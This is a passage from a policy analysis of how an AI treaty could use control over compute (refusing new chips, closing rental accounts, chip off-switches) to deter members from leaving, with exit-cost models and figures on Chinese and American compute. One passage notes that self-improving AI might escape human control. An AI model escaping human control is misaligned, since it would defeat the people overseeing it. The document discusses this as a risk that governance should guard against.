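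Refusing a member new chips does no damage on the first day, because its data centres keep running. It works more slowly than the other two methods, but the loss still builds up quickly as other countries add capacity. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, puts the growth in quarterly sales since 2024 at about 2.5 times a year. If the world's stock grew 2.5 times a year and one member's stock stayed frozen, that member's share of the total would fall to 40 per cent of its original size after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three.

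The harm from being cut off from new chips depends on other countries continuing to add compute. If a treaty stopped all its members from adding compute, a member that left and could not buy chips would keep its rank in compute among them. The more such a treaty slowed AI development, the less members would have to fear from losing access to new chips.

Closing rental accounts takes effect much faster. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reported in May that much of the computing power planned for Southeast Asia would serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years, and that the Chinese company Tencent had agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. The American rule on renting took effect on 19 November 2026 with a 90-day grace period, but suppliers and lenders did not wait for it to end. About two weeks later, *No Red Flags*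 (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cited reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. A treaty could promise departing members a grace period, but their providers might stop serving them before it ended.

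Disabling installed chips would hurt most, because it would reach hardware that the member owns and keeps on its own territory. Chips are not yet designed to allow this. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such functions, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely. Chips sold without them would stay out of reach, but would make up a smaller share of computing power each year. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the chips sold in any two-year period account for 84 per cent of all the computing power sold by the end of that period.

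*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which include kill switches. One of the eight would also gather all chips into monitored facilities, where an operator could cut the power from a single point. That would work against a member caught cheating while inspectors were on site. But a government that has withdrawn can send the inspectors home, and it controls the building. Remote shutdown avoids this problem but raises the question of who would hold the key.

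China's compute supply shows how unevenly the three methods would work. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated that supply in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. It used H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's.

| Where Chinese companies get compute | H100-equivalents | Share | What could take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
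| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 36% | Closing accounts |
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 million | 32% | Nothing directly |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 0.46 million | 16% | Only an off-switch |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million | 16% | Only an off-switch |

Supplier states could therefore take away just over a third of China's compute at once. None of the foreign chips inside China is known to have an off-switch. The total of 2.8 million has a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and the rented part is the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, similarly finds that renting from American cloud companies could add more than 60 per cent to the compute China has at home.

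Losing rented compute would interrupt the training of new models as well as everyday use. Training requires fast connections between the chips, but the customer can be far away. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on distant chips, because signals take too long to travel, but the delay probably doesn't prevent it.

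### How exit cost falls during membership

A member that starts building replacement compute before it leaves the treaty loses less when it is cut off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to compute controlled by other states is worth 100 points a year to a member, and that the member can replace another 20 points each year once it starts building. If it starts on the day it leaves, it loses 100 points in the first year, then 80, 60, 40 and 20, or 300 in all. If it starts three years before leaving, it has already replaced 60 points, so it loses 40 in the first year and 20 in the second, or 60 in all.

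| Years of building before leaving | Losses after leaving | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 300 |
| 1 | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 60, 40, 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 40, 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | none | 0 |

If a member replaces r points a year and still needs m years to finish when it leaves, its exit cost is r × m × (m + 1) ÷ 2. This is roughly proportional to the square of the time remaining, so the earliest years of building reduce it most. In the example, the first year removes 100 points of exit cost and the fifth only 20. A member that began building on the day it joined would have removed four-fifths of its exit cost by its third anniversary. Discounting future losses at 10 per cent a year lowers the 300 only to about 266, because the largest losses come first.

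The example ignores the price of building, which can be high, and assumes that the member gets the treaty's full benefits while it builds. A government might build as insurance, with no plan to leave, for the reasons set out in Clayton and colleagues' model. Its partners could not easily tell insurance from preparation to withdraw, and in either case it would lose less by leaving.

The most doubtful assumption is that access stays worth 100 points, because the best AI chips improve every year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028, even as Huawei's own chips improve. Suppose, in the invented example, that the compute available through the treaty doubled each year, and that the member's own capacity started at a fifth of it and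 also doubled. The member would always lack four-fifths of what the treaty offered, and the absolute loss would grow each year. The loss from leaving falls during membership only if the member's substitutes grow faster than the supply it would lose.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios for China

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note published on 2 December 2026, allows a rough test by comparing two American policies towards China. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. Under the strict one, the United States would enforce its limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for Nvidia's H200. For each policy, Rhodium estimated the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies.

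| Year and Chinese chip output | Gap under looser rules | Gap under strict enforcement | China's compute under strict enforcement, as a share of what it would have under looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times | 58% |
| 2030, weak output | 5 times | 17 times | 29% |
| 2030, strong output | 3 times | 5 times | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the two gaps, assuming the American stock is the same size under both policies, which is only roughly true. Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 gap, which would otherwise be 6 times in that scenario. If we treat the looser rules as membership and strict enforcement as a cut-off, China would lose about 42 per cent of its compute in 2027. By 2030 the loss would be about 40 per cent if Chinese factories did well and 71 per cent if they did badly.

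So even with strong Chinese production, three more years of building would barely shrink the loss in relative terms, because the foreign compute that China could have had under looser rules would also have grown. In the simple example above, three years of building removed 60 per cent of the annual loss, but the Rhodium figures suggest that China's loss from leaving would fall more slowly than that and might rise.

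Under strict enforcement, Chinese output also appears to matter more to the size of the gap in 2030 than anything else. Strong production would give China 3.4 times as much compute as weak production would. Supplier states can influence that output through the machines and memory they sell, so by 2030 controls on these may matter more than controls on finished chips in determining what a member would lose by leaving.

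Rhodium thinks the most likely result is a muddled path between the two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report, that export controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. Delaying China would not be enough for a treaty that had to hold for decades.

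### Which members the threat would bind

*China.* Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Estimates based on customs records, which try to trace where chips end up, are higher. Using Epoch's data, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, since many of its chips are less capable models. China's compute is also spread thinly. It has three of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest one, in Tennessee. Training the largest models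 takes a great many chips in one place, so for that purpose these figures matter more than the national total.

But the United States already withholds from China much of the compute that a treaty could threaten to cut off. If China joined under the rules of December 2026, it would have little foreign compute left to lose by leaving. The treaty would first have to restore China's access, as the 2015 nuclear deal promised to do for Iran's banks. By Rhodium's figures, China would have about 1.7 times as much compute in 2027 under looser rules as under strict ones. That is a large incentive to join, but Beijing has been slow to approve purchases of the H200, which suggests that it might turn down some of the compute to protect its own industry.

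People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). Most governments that rent or import all their compute could not replace it soon enough to matter to them. If a member in the invented example could replace only 5 points a year, it would need 20 years to replace everything, and it would lose a total of 1,050 points if it left the treaty on the day it started.

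Some of these states host large data centres, which gives them less control than it might seem. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between the countries where companies have their headquarters and the countries where production takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov note that neither connection alone gives a government control. A host government that left a treaty could in principle seize the chips on its soil, and they would keep working for a time, but it would need engineers to run them and would have little hope of buying more.

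The threat is weaker against members that need little compute. A country that mainly runs existing models can download capable Chinese ones for free and run them on a modest number of chips. It could also turn to China for hardware if China stayed outside the treaty, but China would have to take those chips from its own customers. Other suppliers would also have little to spare, so a departing member would have to wait behind their existing customers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes chip production as the binding constraint on building AI data centres and says that adding manufacturing capacity takes years (CNAS, 2026).

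Being cut off from compute is hardly a threat to the United States. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there, and the share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but the main companies they rent from are American, so the same government has authority over both the owners and the renters.

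Even the United States would in theory be vulnerable to a refusal of new chips, but other countries would struggle to sustain one. If its 72 per cent of the world's compute stopped growing and the other 28 per cent grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rest of the world would catch up in just over a year. But Taiwan could not keep supplying everyone else at that rate without American chip designs and software. Other hub states could stop American purchases only by disrupting their own production, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for defence.

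China has some protection of the same kind. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a layer-by-layer comparison for Rhodium, rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, and China as dominant in critical raw materials. China could respond to a cut-off by withholding rare earths, as it did in 2025, which would make the cut-off more damaging to the countries that imposed it.

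A treaty that relied on access to compute would therefore bind its members very unequally. It would bind small dependent states most tightly, although they are the least likely to build dangerous AI. It would bind China only to the extent that the treaty restored China's access to compute and China failed to find a replacement. It would bind the United States least, since the United States has the most compute, and it has already left the Iran deal.

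### Whether better algorithms shrink the loss

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how, after DeepSeek released strong models trained on limited hardware, many people argued that such gains had undercut the case for American chip controls. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's finance institute, wrote in August 2026 in *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* that Chinese companies had responded to scarce compute with innovations of their own. If so, cutting a member off may speed up the research that reduces its losses.

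Whether efficiency gains reduce exit cost depends on what the member wants compute for. Suppose the compute needed for any given task falls by two-thirds each year, and the invented member wants only to keep doing what it did on the day it left. It loses 100 points in the first year. In the second year the same work needs about 33 points of compute and the member has built 20, so it can do 60 per cent of the work and loses 40 points. By the third year it has more compute than it needs. Its exit cost is 140 points instead of 300.

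Efficiency does not help a member that wants to keep up with the leading states, because they use the same methods on more chips. Its exit cost stays at 300. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, made this argument when it admired DeepSeek's work but held that in the end "it all comes down to compute". RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly predicted that Chinese models would match American ones on tests that year while the gap in total compute remained.

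One can convert a gap in compute into a delay. A member with G times less compute than the leader can train the leader's present model once growth in its compute and gains in efficiency have together multiplied what it can do by G. If its compute grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency improves threefold (an assumed rate), the two multiply its ability by 7.5 a year, and the delay in years is

log G ÷ log 7.5

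A sixfold gap then means a delay of about 11 months, and a twelvefold gap about 15 months. Each doubling of the gap adds about four months. If a cut-off also slowed the growth of the member's compute to 1.5 times a year, a twelvefold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months.

Recent estimates of the American lead over China are shorter, but they have risen by a similar amount. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, puts the lead at nine months after the November measures, up from between three and six months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives up to nine months. One reason the lead is shorter is that Chinese companies had been training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Parekh notes that in November Washington and the American AI companies moved to block distillation, along with the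 use of smuggled and rented chips. A treaty member could therefore lose access to other members' models as well as their chips. For a member that had relied on copying, the loss might be larger than the formula suggests.

Efficiency gains also make a departing member harder to monitor. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. With threefold gains each year, a project that needs 270,000 H100s today would fit into a centre of that size in three years. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect new training methods to make any fixed compute threshold obsolete, so a limit on compute would also need frequent revision.

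### Whether rapid progress makes the loss decisive

A delay of nine months or two years might be harder to bear in AI than in most technologies if AI systems begin to build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group writes that models cannot yet do this without human help but may be getting close, and that the central dispute is whether the front-runner would then gain a decisive lead. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think it might, and want to use the American advantage in compute while it lasts. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress and expect tighter controls to speed up China's self-reliance.

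If the first group is right, a dependent member that was cut off even briefly might never catch up. A state that rents its compute would then hardly consider leaving the treaty. But a state that owns enough compute to compete would have more reason to leave, because only the treaty would be keeping it from an enormous gain.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reaching self-improving AI first is worth 1,000 points. A member that would lose 300 points by leaving the treaty would gain overall only if leaving raised its chance of being first by more than 30 percentage points. For a member that had reduced its loss from leaving to 60 points, the threshold would be 6 percentage points. If faster AI progress doubled the value of being first but not the loss from leaving, the thresholds would fall to 15 and 3 percentage points. If it doubled both, they would not change. Rapid progress therefore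 makes leaving more tempting when it raises the value of being first by a larger proportion than the value of ordinary access to compute.

This calculation leaves out the danger that makes such a treaty attractive, which is that self-improving AI might escape human control. A government that took this danger seriously would put a much lower value on the prize, or a negative one. It might still leave the treaty if it believed a rival was about to. Rhodium describes a related argument among supporters of strict controls, that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down as well.

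How quickly a member could build a dangerous system also affects which method of withholding compute would work. Refusing new chips to a member that needed five years would hurt it long before it finished, but a member that needed only one year and already had enough chips might finish before the refusal did it much harm. Closing that member's rental accounts would help only to the extent that its project used rented chips, and an off-switch would have to be in its chips before it decided to leave the treaty. According to estimates Ansari cites, off-switches could not become widespread until sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, even if chip companies began developing them now.

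## Treaty terms that change the incentive to build alternatives

A treaty that makes access to compute depend on membership gives its members a reason to stay, but also a reason to build their own supply. The treaty's terms partly determine which reason is stronger. Most published proposals focus on catching violations, and fewer consider how a compliant member would respond to its dependence.

### What three proposals make members depend on

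Belfield modelled the Secure Chips Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safeguards for AI development, and only states that met them could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. A state that fell short could regain access by complying again. Among suppliers, only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part. Belfield expects the threat of losing access to last because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot usefully stockpile them.

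Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, research into training with less compute, and domestic chip industries, but replies that American export controls already create these incentives and that self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away". Since that was written in 2024, Huawei's growth has given China a fallback, though China remains far from matching Nvidia. The point about existing controls also doesn't apply to a country like France, which can buy Nvidia's chips freely today and would face a new threat of being cut off. Its natural response would be to sign the agreement and start building its own chip industry. A member in good standing could presumably buy advanced chipmaking machines as well as chips, so the agreement might even help it become self-sufficient.

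The Compute Pause Button proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further by also controlling chips that members already owned. Each chip would be licensed for a fixed amount of computation. Once it had used this up, it would stop or slow down sharply until an outside authority issued a new licence. The authority could refuse if, for example, someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country. Operators could load new licences from a storage device, so the system would not need an internet connection. A version in the chips' existing control software might be ready within a year, but a well-resourced state could tamper with it.

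A government that distrusted the authority would have more reason to build its own supply than under Belfield's agreement, because a refusal could stop services that were already running. China reacted strongly to the suspicion that the H20 had such a function. Al Ramiah and colleagues focus mainly on counting and capping domestic production. Chipmakers would need licences to produce above a set level, and any that exceeded their quotas could lose access to lithography machines and design software. Their examples of governments that might allocate quotas are the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China, which has the strongest motive to make unlicensed chips.

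*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that rival governments could trust. A tamper-proof case would hold each AI chip and a second processor that checked the chip's work against agreed rules. The chip would accept new rules only if a group of major powers had all signed them. A member would then depend on agreement among those powers, and no single supplier could change the terms.

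Aarne and Petrie accept that a member state with its own chip plants could leave gradually by making chips without the second processor, but they think the other members would have time to react. That expectation is reasonable if the state still has to build the plants, but less so for China, which already has some.

They also calculate when a major power would prefer to stay in such an agreement. Suppose that the existing balance of power is worth 1 to it, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If breaking the agreement first gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning, doing so is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, before allowing for catastrophe. The power should therefore stay if it thinks an uncontrolled race has more than about an 11 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, close to the 10 per cent that Aarne and Petrie reach. A secure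 chip supply of its own would improve its chance of winning. If that chance rose to 90 per cent, the power should stay only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 26 per cent.

### Limits on the hub state's power to cut supply

A treaty could list the only grounds for stopping supply, such as an inspectors' finding confirmed by a vote of the other members. It could also require several months' notice and rule out cut-offs over unrelated disputes, such as tariffs. Clayton and colleagues showed that a hub state can gain from limiting itself in this way, because other states then have less reason to leave its network.

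The invented member from the previous chapter shows how the limit would work. It loses 300 points if it is cut off unprepared, but 60 if it has spent three years building alternatives, so preparing saves it 240 points in a cut-off. If the preparation itself loses it 60 points, the member should build only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 25 per cent. Treaty terms that lowered its estimate from 40 to 15 per cent would persuade it not to build. Without alternatives, it would still lose 300 points by withdrawing, so a promise that protected the member would also keep it in the treaty.

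This term is weak because the hub state can leave the treaty too, as the United States left the Iran deal while Iran was complying. Domestic law may not prevent this. Congress had required the president to give it 120 days' warning before starting to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional. Long contracts are not much safer. A new American law overrode the 30-year agreement to supply fuel to India's Tarapur nuclear plant.

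A treaty can give the hub state more to lose by leaving. It could require the other suppliers to keep serving compliant members after the hub state left. Taiwan and the Netherlands could do so only if the United States stopped applying its foreign direct product rule to those sales, and a government willing to abandon the treaty would probably bring the rule back. The hub state could also deliver chips in advance, so that it would already have kept part of its promise if it left. Even without these terms, written conditions would help against the more common danger of policy changing from month to month. If conditions had been fixed in advance, the halt in H20 sales and the later demand for a share of the revenue would both have been breaches.

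### Guaranteed access for members that comply

A limit on cut-offs protects a member from punishment, but not from shortages or from a supplier that prefers other customers. A guarantee would entitle each compliant member to a certain amount of compute. One model is the fuel bank that the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Kazakhstan in 2017, which holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor. Countries in good standing with inspectors can buy from the bank if their normal supply fails, so they have less reason to build enrichment plants as insurance.

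Uranium can be stored for decades, but a stockpile of chips would lose most of its value within a few years as the world's computing power grew. Members would do better with a claim on future production, such as 2 per cent of each year's output. Chips are already scarce, so to meet this claim suppliers would have to turn away customers who might pay more, and their governments would need the legal power to compel them.

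A guarantee might also help a member leave. The member could comply for five years, collect its chips and then withdraw with a large stock that nobody could switch off. Supplying the compute as a rented service would prevent this, but it would also expose the member to a sudden cut-off, which is the risk that leads states to build alternatives.

A member could own enough chips for hospitals, public administration and ordinary business, and rent whatever it needed for the most advanced work. The chips it owned would let it survive a cut-off. If the member left, those chips would fall behind within a year or two, so they would give it little help in building a leading AI system. Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for chips under shared rules. Small clusters could always run anything, and larger ones could always run programs that the authorities had already approved.

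Guaranteed compute would be easier to supply if the treaty restricted how members could use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model took. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The draft suggests offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reason to join. A member could then receive plenty of compute without getting closer to a forbidden model, as long as it stayed in the treaty and the monitoring worked.

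### Whether China should have access

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety without offering it chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he calls for coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls" and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked his September essay, which had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them.

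Under this plan, China would accept limits only if it feared the same dangers or wanted the United States to accept limits too. There is some hope of that. Amodei welcomed steps the White House took in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which does not depend on trade in chips. But under a treaty on these terms, the United States could not threaten to take away compute that China had never received.

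Others argue that selling American chips to China preserves leverage. Howard Lutnick put this most crudely when he spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted." Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that sales would keep Chinese companies on American technology and deny customers to Huawei. On this view, China would have more to lose from a later cutoff, and Huawei would have less money and fewer developers to help it replace Nvidia.

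The main evidence against this view is that Beijing limited purchases of both the H20 and the H200 when Washington allowed them, as one would expect if it saw dependence as a danger. Sales would also give China compute that it could keep using after any break. Renting out compute would avoid that problem, but the new American rule restricts it.

The two sides are partly planning for different lengths of time. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that even an extra year or two for safety work would greatly reduce the risk. Withholding chips fits that aim because a rival with less compute takes longer to catch up. It fits a decades-long treaty much less well, because China would spend those decades building a complete supply of its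 own. The United States could keep the controls for now and offer to relax them in exchange for verified limits, but that offer loses value each year as Chinese production grows.

### Shared control and hubs on both sides

If several states had to act together to cut a member off, the member would have less to fear from any one of them. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep running, which any one of several major states could sign. To switch a chip off, all of those states would have to withhold their signatures.

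The voting rule matters more than the number of states. Suppose five states can sign, and each independently has a one in five chance of refusing in a given year.

| Signatures needed to keep a chip running | Chance that it stops |
|---|---|
| One named state | 20% |
| All five states | 67% |
| Any three of the five | 6% |
| Any one of the five | 0.03% |

If every signature is necessary, sharing control therefore makes a member less secure than relying on a single state. States also don't decide independently, as Russia found when the issuers of the dollar and the euro froze its reserves together. A member would get the protection in the bottom row only if the signers included rivals, such as the United States and China.

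That protection also weakens enforcement, because a member that broke the treaty could keep its chips running with the support of just one signer. The United States and China could each sign for themselves, so neither could lose its compute this way. The rule suits small, dependent states better, since they are the most likely to build their own supply out of fear and the least able to win an AI race.

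For great powers, Aarne and Petrie consider a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's compute. They expect the threat alone to help a state that was falling behind negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. The power would be dangerous in a crisis, because shutting down a rival's data centres might look like the start of a war. Each side would also need to be sure that the other had not hidden a back door in the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two supervising processors in every chip, one made by each bloc, and having the chip lock itself if they disagreed. They estimate that this would add perhaps 10 per cent to the chip's price, compared with 5 per cent for one processor.

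Shared control could also extend to making the chips. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has the whole supply chain for advanced chips today, and suggest that a treaty could deliberately divide it so that no bloc could make them alone. This is the best available way to deter a hub state from leaving. The United States lost very little by abandoning the Iran deal, but it would lose a great deal by leaving a treaty that also guaranteed its supply of, say, Chinese magnets or some essential part of each chip.

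Few governments would choose to depend on a rival for long if they could avoid it. Since 2025 the United States has been paying for magnet plants and China for chip plants, each to end its dependence on the other. Ansari warns that chipmaking, whose concentration makes control through hardware possible, may not stay concentrated much longer than it would take to develop the mechanisms for that control. A treaty that relied on hubs on both sides would probably have to stop its members from duplicating them.

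### Limits on members' own chip production

Few proposals in the literature directly limit what members may build. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only two, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Scher and colleagues, capped chip production. These were also the only two that controlled exports of chipmaking equipment.

Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on the precedents of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly quotas for making controlled drugs, and OPEC, the oil producers' group. Scher and colleagues propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, stopping production at any plant that inspectors could not track. Limits on chip production should be fairly easy to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could now build a secret plant for the most advanced chips, because it would be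 too large and complex to hide.

A treaty could cap how much foreign compute a member may replace and still let it build some as insurance. In the earlier example, a member that built freely could replace all 100 points of foreign compute in five years and then leave without losing any. If the treaty let it replace only 40 points, it would lose 60, 40 and 20 points in the three years after leaving, or 120 in all, and this total would not fall further while the cap held. The member would still have its own 40 points if the hub state cut it off unfairly.

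A cap based on current output would preserve the lead of whichever state was ahead. A freeze now would require China to stop expanding an industry that is still far behind and to trust American promises instead. A state that gave up its plants would also need years to rebuild them if the hub state left the treaty.

A government might still accept the cap. If the treaty already restricted training, extra chips would have fewer valuable uses, and a plant would be valuable mainly as insurance, which guaranteed supply could partly replace. The cap would also bind the government's rivals. In Clayton and colleagues' model, governments that each build alternatives end up worse off than if they had all held back, so a joint limit could benefit all of them. The hub state would have to give something up too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their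 agreement, and they justify this only by the danger, which they regard as a risk of human extinction.

The 1951 treaty on European coal and steel is a partial precedent. After the Second World War, the Allies limited West German steel output to about 11 million tonnes a year and controlled sales of coal and steel from the Ruhr. The treaty put the coal and steel industries of West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg under a common authority, which could set production quotas in a severe crisis and did so for steel in 1980. West Germany accepted because the new rules also bound France and replaced restrictions that had applied only to West Germany. The treaty ran for its full 50 years.

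China might likewise be attracted to exchanging American export controls for limits that also applied to the United States. But West Germany in 1951 was still under Allied occupation, wanted to regain its standing, and relied on the same allies for its defence. China is a nuclear power with a growing chip industry. It would have little reason to accept a cap that left it permanently behind, so the cap would probably have to let China expand while the United States held back.
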